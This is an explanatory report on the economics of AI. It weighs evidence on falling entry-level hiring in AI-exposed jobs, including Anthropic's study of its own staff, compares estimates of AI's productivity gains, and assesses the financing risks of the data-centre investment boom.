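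ADP's records are not a representative sample, because its clients are larger than the typical American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, shows a gap of 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at about 21 and 23 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs gaining. Part of the mismatch may come from the Census Bureau's revised immigration estimates, which changed the weights behind the 2024 survey. Because the ADP sample is unrepresentative, multiplying the 19 percent by the number of young Americans would not give a reliable count of missing jobs.

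These tests make it unlikely that technology firms or interest rates alone explain the decline. A steady trend that started before ChatGPT, or a general slump in demand for graduates, could still explain much of it.

### Firms with and without AI

ADP does not disclose its clients' names, so the Stanford economists cannot tell which of them use AI. As a proxy, they group states by how heavily residents use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest. The heavy-use states include places with many technology firms, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing adopters with everyone else.

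Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms directly, using American résumés and job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms while senior employment kept rising, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. The timing casts some doubt on whether AI caused the fall, since few firms could have handed much work to AI within months of ChatGPT's release. Firms that were already replacing juniors with specialists may also have been more likely to advertise for AI engineers.

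The best evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in eleven exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and journalism. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes after chatbots arrived between workers who used them and those who didn't, and between workers whose employers encouraged their use and those whose employers didn't. They found no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects above about 1 percent. Workers reported saving roughly 3 percent of their time.

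The Danish study measures actual use of AI and has excellent records, so it deserves a lot of weight for the period it covers. It is less informative about beginners, because the people surveyed about their jobs were already employed. It also ended before AI agents became common.

Studies from France and Canada reached different results. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, which is close to the Stanford result. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little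 exposure to AI, which suggests a weak labour market for all young people.

Most American studies and some British ones find some decline in entry-level hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, counts these findings as support for the Stanford paper. The effects are often small or uncertain. Anthropic's March 2026 study estimated that the rate at which young people start jobs in exposed occupations had fallen 14 percent since 2022. TechInformed noted that the result was barely statistically significant, and that some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to college.

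### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic has reorganised its work around AI more thoroughly than almost any other firm, and it has now studied its own workforce. The report by Wilmers and colleagues, released on October 16, 2026, draws on employment records, usage logs, calendars, interview scorecards and conversations with 17 employees. They present the company as a possible early sign of what will happen at other firms.

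Juniors made up 27 percent of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9 percent by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. Outside the technical departments, the junior share hardly changed. This comparison between departments is a little like the within-firm comparison in the payroll study, and it suggests that Anthropic didn't simply become more selective in all its hiring.

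These are shares, and Anthropic tripled in size within a year. If a firm grew from 1,000 people to 3,000 with the proportions that Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes from the report, including a fall in technical staff from 61 to 56 percent of the total, its junior technical staff would grow from about 128 people to about 235. Anthropic may well employ more young engineers than it used to, while hiring far fewer than a firm growing that fast once would have.

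In an April survey, about a third of Anthropic managers who oversee machine-learning staff and a fifth of those who oversee software engineers reported hiring less because of AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that returns on intuition are "much greater than before", so the company looks for people with a lot of experience. But staff only started talking about needing fewer juniors in January 2026, so AI is a less natural explanation for whatever part of the decline came earlier. A famous company with a soaring valuation can also attract experienced engineers it couldn't have hired in 2024.

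The report's best-known figure is that agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee in August 2026. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1. Park (2026) explains how the researchers counted in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the methods. They added up the running time of agents that employees had started, including helper agents, and left out waits of more than half an hour. For people, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. An engineer who keeps six agents running all week therefore produces a ratio of six to one, whether the agents finish a product or only run slow tests. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

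The output figures are more useful. Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes in mid-2026 as in December 2025, sales staff closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers followed 192 engineers who had started using agents regularly and 74 who hadn't, and found that output rose after adoption. They also compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the system. Colleagues deleted or reversed both about equally often. That is decent evidence that the extra code wasn't junk, though it doesn't show that anybody needed it. Keen engineers probably adopted agents first, and the report notes that adoption was not random.

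In Anthropic's agent sessions, the agent spends about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The share of sessions that staff spend managing agents instead of doing the work itself rose from 10 to 22 percent. The median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. One design team that used to write short texts for the company's website handed the job to AI in the spring and now writes instructions and tests for Claude. The new tasks went to the existing team, leaving none for a beginner who would have joined to write the website texts.

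Outside researchers interviewed by The Guardian were sceptical of the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, saw it as the work of a company that wants people to buy its shares, which The Guardian expected to be listed as soon as November. He also noted that no outside auditor had checked the report. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to shift programming to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Frank, speaking about the labour market in general, said that firms were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic and that some bosses credit AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

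Posada's objection is a good reason to discount the report's tone, and Anthropic has released no raw data that would let anyone redo the calculations. The objection is a weaker reason to doubt the hiring shares, which are based on simple counts, or the accompanying admission that "employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with." The report makes that admission after listing what Anthropic does for its staff, such as offering stock ownership and help in moving to new roles.

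### Where the next experts would come from

The routine work that beginners do covers part of the cost of training them. Suppose a trainee accountant costs $80,000 a year, does routine work worth $70,000 and takes up $10,000 of a senior colleague's time. The firm loses $20,000 a year. After three years it has spent $60,000 to train a competent accountant, and it can recover that money if the accountant stays. If AI can now do the same routine work for $20,000, the trainee's work is worth only $20,000 a year to the firm, and the three years of training cost $210,000.

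Each firm then has a reason to hire experienced people and let other firms train them. If every firm does this, the supply of experienced people shrinks as they retire. Economists call this an externality, because the firm that pays to train someone may see a competitor get the benefit. Garicano and Rayo, and separately Ide, have published models in which AI breaks the bargain between novices and their employers in roughly this way.

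Some evidence supports the early steps of this story. The payroll records show fewer beginners in exposed occupations and experienced workers doing well where tacit knowledge matters. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, engineers reported fewer chances to mentor and fewer questions from junior colleagues, who now ask Claude. The firm described earlier that stopped needing junior analysts is another example.

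There can't yet be evidence of the last step, an actual shortage of experts, because someone who failed to find a first job at 23 in 2023 is only 26 now. The place to look is the next age group, people aged 26 to 30. In the payroll study, those in the most exposed jobs are behind their less exposed peers by 5 to 7 points, depending on which firms the sample includes, and only the larger estimate is clearly different from zero. If the shortage of beginners is moving up the age range as they get older, that gap should grow over the next few years even if AI stops improving. It would also grow if AI became good enough to replace people with five years' experience, so the two causes would be hard to tell apart.

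The shortage of experts might never happen. In the task experiments, novices gained more from AI than experts did, so beginners may become competent sooner and cost less to train. If experts do become scarce, their pay will rise, and training will look like a better investment. But a firm that notices the shortage in 2032 will wait years for its new trainees to become competent.

### What would show that AI is the cause

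As with productivity, the best test would be to choose at random which firms get AI and then count the beginners each firm employs. Firms rarely agree to that, so researchers will probably have to rely on events that firms don't control, such as a supplier raising its prices sharply or a regulator delaying a product in one country.

It would be useful to join payroll records to records of how much AI each firm uses and for which tasks. Convincing evidence that AI reduces hiring would show that firms with the same hiring trend diverged only after some began using AI heavily, that hiring fell most for the tasks AI had taken over, and that the result held among graduates alone. The result would also have to appear in national data, not just ADP's. Executives' forecasts of small staff cuts over the next three years are not a substitute for this evidence.

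Even a perfect comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't could miss part of its effect on jobs, because adopters take business from their rivals. Firms can also hold back hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to improve. If young people in jobs exposed to AI fared just as badly at firms that barely use it, that would be strong evidence of another cause, but only after researchers had ruled out that those firms were holding back hiring in anticipation of better AI.

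## How large could the gain for the whole economy be?

Adding up the gains of firms that adopt AI would overstate the gain for the whole economy, because adopters take some of their extra business from rivals. So economists mostly estimate the economy-wide gain by starting from tasks rather than firms. The best-known estimate, from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. The Economist later attacked this estimate as too low.

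### A saving times the size of what is saved

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth doing with AI × average saving on labour costs × labour's share of all costs

Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year, about the size of the American one. On Acemoglu's figures, tasks exposed to AI account for 20 percent of that, or $6 trillion. Within ten years AI is worth using on 23 percent of those tasks, or $1.38 trillion. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of that work, or about $740 billion. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost, or about $200 billion, which is 0.66 percent of the economy's output.

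The formula is a version of a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task takes up 5 percent of an economy's spending and its cost falls by a tenth, the economy can produce everything it did before with 0.5 percent fewer resources, freeing them to produce something else. People and money then move around and prices change, but in a competitive economy these small shifts add almost nothing, because the last dollar already earns about the same in every use.

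That reasoning fails where jobs carry a pay premium. If firms target those jobs with AI, as Acemoglu and Restrepo think firms did with earlier automation, the formula overstates the gain.

### Where Acemoglu's inputs came from

The 20 percent comes from GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in O*NET, which are also the source of the exposure scores in the payroll study. Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could do more than half of its activities, and weighted occupations by their total wages.

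The 23 percent is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which estimated the share of vision tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years. Acemoglu applied the figure to all exposed tasks because he had no equivalent for language models, and he conceded that this was not "an innocuous step".

He estimated the saving on labour by averaging an early result from the customer-support study, about 14 percent, with the result of an experiment in which office workers using ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster. He left out an experiment in which programmers finished a standard exercise 55.8 percent faster, because few jobs resemble it. Including it would have raised the total to 0.89 percent.

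Acemoglu then argued that 0.66 percent was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks, such as boiling an egg, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on the patient's history and nobody has a large set of confirmed diagnoses to learn from. In hard tasks, he expected AI to copy the average professional. He guessed that 73 percent of exposed tasks were easy and that AI would save only 7 percent of labour costs on the hard ones, which lowered his estimate to 0.53 percent.

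### Why another pair of economists got ten times as much

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the research. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, last updated in November 2026, lists those inputs as 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent, which give a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years. Substituting their inputs into Acemoglu's calculation one at a time shows where the difference between the two estimates comes from.

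| Input changed from Acemoglu's value to Aghion and Bunel's | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Tasks exposed: 20% to 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks worth doing with AI: 23% to 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs: 27% to 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs: 53.5% to 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | 6.8% |

The estimates differ mostly because Acemoglu assumes firms will use AI on 4.6 percent of tasks, while Aghion and Bunel assume 30 percent. Even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6 percent at no cost, it would free only about 2.5 percent of the economy's resources. Better models therefore matter most if they make it worthwhile for firms to use AI on a wider range of work.

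Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that doesn't depend on these inputs. They assumed that AI would resemble earlier technological revolutions, which gave 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. This avoids guessing about tasks, but whether AI will resemble those revolutions is a large part of the question.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The newest inputs come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which the Anthropic Institute published in September. The paper gives three scenarios but no probabilities for them. All gains in the table are relative to an economy without AI.

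| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost when they do | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Gain in TFP** | **0.7%** | **3.1%** | **13.4%** |
| Gain in GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
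| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Cognitive occupations here are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which make up about 62 percent of US employment. The economists express the fall in cost in logs (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80) and set labour's share at 60 percent. The gain in the substantial scenario is then 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent, while their full model gives 3.1 percent.

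The modest scenario uses nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's forecast, but the gain arrives in six years from 2024 instead of ten.

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also buy more equipment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Acemoglu makes the same adjustment and gets a GDP gain of roughly 1 percent over the decade, or about 1.5 percent if firms invest as much as they did in earlier automation. He warns that GDP then overstates the benefit, because people must consume less to pay for the additional machines.

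The share of AI use that is automation does not appear in the TFP formula. For a given saving, it affects who receives the gain but not how large the gain is. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while capital owners' income is 81 percent higher. A critic can therefore refute Acemoglu's low forecast without refuting his complaint about the direction of AI.

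Wages also depend on how readily investors supply capital. If the supply is perfectly elastic, as in Caselli and Manning's long run, the average wage in the substantial scenario rises by 5.6 percent. If the supply rises by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in the return on capital, the average wage falls by 1.6 percent. TFP is nearly the same in both cases. The main scenarios assume an elasticity between these two.

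Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that 18 economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft before publication without being asked to endorse it. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one already understated what the data show. The American public's expectations fall between the two scenarios. Running the answers from an August 2026 survey of 10,980 adults through the model gave a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030. But about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, and 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

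### How the inputs look in 2026

Acemoglu's experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Two years later, Korinek and colleagues used records of how people use Claude at work to estimate that AI affected 14 percent of tasks in the American economy in mid-2026. This estimate is conservative because they counted AI assistance at half weight and ignored tasks where few people used it. They assumed that people used AI in 10 percent of the cases where it could help. That is well below the 18 percent of firms that reported using AI to the Census Bureau in late 2025, because those firms use it for only some of their work.

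They put the saving per use at 0.30 to 0.45 in logs, about a quarter of what estimates based on Claude conversations suggest. The middle value gives

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.0029

or about 0.3 percent so far. That is close to the 0.29 percent that executives in four countries reported over three years, although they were estimating output per worker, not TFP. It is also more than two fifths of what Acemoglu expected in ten years. For his total to prove right, AI's contribution would have to stop growing after a little more than doubling. That seems unlikely when British firms nearly doubled their own estimate during 2026.

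The Remote Labor Index directly measures AI's progress on complete pieces of work. AI agents are given real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the index is the share on which their work is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

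A sixteenfold rise in 13 months makes the 23 percent figure taken from computer vision look badly out of date. It also weakens Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks, since a client's project usually has no simple measure of success. But an agent that succeeds 41 percent of the time saves a client money only if checking its work costs less than 41 percent of what it would cost to do the project by hand. The projects also cover only work that people can do remotely on a computer, which excludes much of the economy.

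In May 2026 Acemoglu told MIT Technology Review that he remained sceptical, in an interview reposted as CuencaHighLife's *Nobel prize winning economist remains skeptical that AI will replace human workers*. Developments Today's *A prominent AI skeptic has not changed his core view* summarises his argument that one job involves many activities, file formats, databases and personal judgements. An X-ray technician, for example, takes images but also handles patients' histories and records. If each activity needs its own connection to other software and its own supervision, replacing the technician with AI agents may not be worthwhile. In June he told Fortune that productivity rises only where machines do a task significantly more cheaply or better than people, and that the cost of fitting them into a business can cancel out the gain.

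Problems with reliability and integration are good reasons to keep the formula's inputs low, because they reduce both the share of tasks worth doing with AI and the saving on each. The X-ray technician example is better evidence about jobs than about productivity, because the formula counts the saving on each task whether or not a job disappears. Acemoglu also gave these answers before the 41.3 percent score, although the score is weak evidence of how well agents would fit into a hospital's systems.

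Optimists can misuse the formula too. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extrapolates from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to predict an average productivity effect of 175.1 percent over the next ten years. It multiplies this by the 19.9 percent of tasks exposed to AI and a labour share of 57 percent to get a gain of about 20 percent. This omits the share of exposed tasks worth doing with AI, as if firms would use it on all of them. It also treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. Someone who becomes 175 percent more productive does the same work in 36 percent of the time, so the saving is 64 percent. With that saving and Acemoglu's estimate that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth doing with AI, the gain for the whole economy is 1.7 percent if customers buy the same amount of the cheaper work, or 2.6 percent if they keep spending as much on it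 as before.

After these corrections, a projection based on much better models is only three to four times Acemoglu's figure. A gain of several percent over ten years looks more likely than 0.66 percent, but it requires much wider use as well as better models. The substantial scenario would require the share of the economy's work done by AI to rise from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 12 percent by the start of 2030.

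### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only work that people already do. Acemoglu lists four ways AI can raise productivity: automating tasks, helping people with tasks they keep, improving machines at tasks already automated, and creating new tasks. His estimate includes only the first two.

Acemoglu set aside improvements to existing automation because generative AI mostly affects different tasks from those that robots and older software took over. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, on the forum LessWrong, says the paper's "chief sin" is dismissing these improvements and new tasks without good evidence. Its examples include algorithms that improve Google's search results without using more computing power. The objection has become stronger since 2024, because Google's model has sped up the company's software toolkit, improving work that a computer was already doing. Korinek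 and colleagues also leave out such improvements, but acknowledge that they could be important.

New products and new tasks could matter more than any cost saving. Someone who applied the formula to electricity in the 1880s might have counted the savings from cheaper lighting and missed the refrigerator and the radio. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could add more than automation, but he leaves them out because he doesn't think the industry is trying to create them. His forecast therefore partly assumes the poor direction of AI development that he criticises.

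Faster research is the hardest omission to judge. A better method can raise productivity throughout the economy, including in tasks where AI isn't used. Acemoglu thought large effects of this kind unlikely within ten years. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and still find a small effect. They assume that society spends a fixed share of GDP on research in any given year, so AI speeds up research by raising GDP. If GDP is 5 percent higher, annual TFP growth rises only from 1.00 to 1.05 percent. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger by 2030, but it would eventually be about 10 percent larger if the additional research continued.

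They call this a lower bound, and several of their reviewers agreed that it may be too low. The model leaves out the feedback loop in which research speeds up automation and automation speeds up research. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace suggests that this loop exists in at least one industry.

The size of the possible gain depends on the steps that remain slow. Aghion and colleagues draw on the economist William Baumol's observation that as farming became much more productive, its share of GDP shrank, so further progress in farming now adds little to growth. The same can happen to any work that AI makes much more productive, leaving growth to depend on work that is essential and hard to improve. Economists call these slow steps weak links. For example, even if a laboratory could design a thousand drugs a day, it would still have to wait for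 the trials.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the disagreement over how much weak links matter. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI automates both production and research, but growth stays slow because labour remains essential and improves slowly. Davidson and co-authors find that growth could accelerate without limit if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The formula can't resolve this disagreement because it assumes small changes.

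AI can also increase GDP while making people worse off. Acemoglu's examples are addictive social media, deepfakes, and cyberattacks that force companies to spend more on defence. In a study he uses, Instagram and TikTok users would pay to keep the apps while others have them, but would prefer that nobody had them. From this study, he roughly estimates that the apps bring in $53 per user each month and leave society $19 worse off. If AI expanded such activities until they added 2 percent to GDP, welfare would fall by 2 × 19/53, or 0.72 percent. He calls the exercise very speculative, and the loss depends on how much of AI's growth takes this form. But the formula leaves out such losses, and official GDP would record them as gains.

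### Looking for AI in the official statistics

A gain of about 0.3 percent spread over two years adds roughly 0.15 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which Korinek and colleagues put at 1 percent a year without AI. National statistics are too noisy to show so small a change. The three scenarios differ very little until 2027, and the economists conclude that nobody can yet rule any of them out. The effect should be even harder to find in Europe if executives' forecasts are right, since German executives expect less than half the productivity gain that American executives expect over the next three years.

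Output per hour, the productivity measure usually reported in the news, is a particularly poor guide to what AI has contributed, because it also rises when companies build data centres or drop their least productive work in a downturn. TFP removes the effect of extra equipment, but it is a residual, so it includes errors in measuring output, hours and capital. The productivity J-curve can also make it understate a real gain.

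By 2030, annual TFP growth would be 1.2 percent in the modest scenario, 2.3 percent in the substantial one and 7.3 percent in the extreme one. In the substantial scenario, GDP would be growing by 5.4 percent a year, faster than the 4.7 percent the US reached in 1999 at the height of the dot-com boom.

If most AI use is automation, the labour share should fall as this growth occurs. BLS's figure for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947, is consistent with this, but the share had already been declining for decades before people began using chatbots at work.

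## What happens if the investment boom outruns the gains?

National statistics already show spending on AI but can't yet show its effect on productivity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta plan 2026 capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion. This is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2025 total at about $410 billion. Part of the increase reflects higher prices. *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念* (许) reports that Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion last summer, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive.

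The four companies and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on equipment, buildings, energy and leases, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres out of profits. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. They now borrow much more, and the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with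 good credit ratings.

### What the spending has to earn

A data centre has to earn back its cost before it wears out, plus a return for whoever paid for it:

earnings needed per year = cost ÷ years of use + cost × rate of return

If $740 billion of assets last five years and investors want an 8 percent return, the companies need about $207 billion in the first year, before paying for power and staff. Of that, $148 billion recovers the cost of the assets and $59 billion is the return. Less money remains invested as the assets age, so a level annual payment that earned the same 8 percent would be about $185 billion.

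The answer depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Google assumes six years for servers and networking equipment, which account for about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure. Data centres account for the other 35 percent, and Google assumes they last seven to 40 years. The last column below applies those proportions to all four companies and assumes that data centres last 20 years.

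| Life of the chips | Needed per year if everything lasts as long as the chips | Needed per year if 35% is buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $306 billion | $232 billion |
| Five years | $207 billion | $168 billion |
| Six years | $183 billion | $152 billion |

These sums cover only one year's spending. If the companies spent $740 billion every year on assets that last five years, by the fifth year they would be paying for five years of purchases at once and would need about $920 billion a year. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

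If power, staff and other running costs take 40 cents of each dollar of sales, earning $207 billion requires $345 billion in sales.

### What AI earns now

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so it exceeds actual revenue when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion, which brings the two companies' combined run rate to roughly $150 billion.

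Adding the cloud companies' AI sales would count much of the same money twice. In mid-2026 those sales were running at more than $25 billion a year at Amazon and $37 billion at Microsoft. According to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter alone. That money came from OpenAI's customers and investors.

The comparison leaves out revenue that AI adds to other businesses, such as Google's and Meta's advertising, because nobody reports it separately. Some of the $740 billion also has little to do with AI, since Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. Even so, current sales look too small to pay for the 2026 assets, let alone those of 2027.

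Investors are betting on growth, and so far they have been right. You and Bye (2026) found in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. They say the two companies are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. If the November figure of $150 billion doubled every year, it would pass $920 billion in a little over two and a half years. But Anthropic has warned in its filings that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*), and the labs cannot pay all their revenue to data centre owners.

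Anthropic has less room for a slowdown than its growth suggests. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $71 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Some of these contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

### How much American growth depends on the boom

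Headline investment figures exaggerate how much the AI boom adds to GDP. Suppose an American company builds a $100 million data centre and spends $60 million of that on servers from Taiwan. GDP measures only what the country itself produces, so statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports from the $100 million of investment, and the data centre adds $40 million.

Estimates of the investment boom's contribution to growth are very large when they don't subtract imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. James Knightley of the bank ING put the share at about 50 percent for the year to the second quarter of 2026, using a broad definition that includes data centres. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, allowed for imports and concluded that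 AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025, Gizmodo reported.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Board produced an estimate in between. They estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The contribution would have been larger without imports, since net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points.

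US growth reached 4.3 percent in the third quarter, the fastest in three years. Analysts at the research firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment had subtracted about 1.5 points from it, partly because companies were buying ahead of a tariff due in December, according to Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that those imports and investment in computers and software roughly cancelled out.

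Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which the Fed economists count, and this probably explains much of the gap between zero and 0.73. American builders do that work, so a collapse in AI investment would directly hurt the United States mainly through construction. Taiwan and other exporters would bear much of the fall in chip orders.

### How disappointment would spread

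Americans spend more when their shares rise, and in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), Baker attributes the third quarter's 3.8 percent growth in consumption largely to the stock market. That boost could end without a crash. Chinn estimated in the summer that if household wealth merely stayed flat in 2026 after inflation, consumption would grow about one percentage point less and GDP about two thirds of a point less. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to keep wealth flat, according to Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026).

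Gita Gopinath, formerly the International Monetary Fund's second-in-command, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and cut GDP growth by about two percentage points. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November 2026, though prices then partly recovered.

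In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England described American share prices as close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. By July 2026 it was also worried that investors were buying shares with much more borrowed money, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Borrowing speeds up a fall because investors who owe money have to sell when prices drop. The Bank found that hedge funds cutting their debts had amplified the swings in November, and warned that they might also sell government bonds in a worse shock.

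**Debt.** In its December 2025 report, the Bank estimated that spending on AI infrastructure would likely total about $5 trillion over five years, with roughly half of the money coming from outside the companies. Some of that outside money is private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks or bond markets. Meta, for example, has agreed to pay only 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will then rent the buildings. Other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion or so, which need not appear among Meta's debts.

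Such deals often use a separate company that borrows against the tenant's rent. The tenant may also promise to cover some of the losses, so the risk can return to it at the worst moment. The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Few lenders can see all of this exposure. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one market is now more likely to spread to others.

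The borrowing may also be making loans more expensive for everyone else while the boom lasts. The Bank thinks demand for capital could be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. Baker doubts the common view that AI spending explains most of the one-percentage-point rise in the ten-year US Treasury rate over the past year, because investors may just expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher.

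Suppliers that finance their customers take on extra risk. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. This is legal and may be sensible, because the lab gets the computing it needs to win customers. If the lab doesn't win them, the cloud company loses its investment and its biggest customer at once.

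Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and received $10 billion from it last quarter, nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. Amazon and Alphabet have both invested billions in Anthropic, which also buys computing from them.

GDP growth depends on the change in investment, so growth slows as soon as spending stops rising. In a $30 trillion economy, an increase in domestically produced AI investment from $300 billion to $450 billion adds half a percentage point to growth that year. If investment stays at $450 billion the next year, it adds nothing, and if it falls back to $300 billion, it subtracts half a point.

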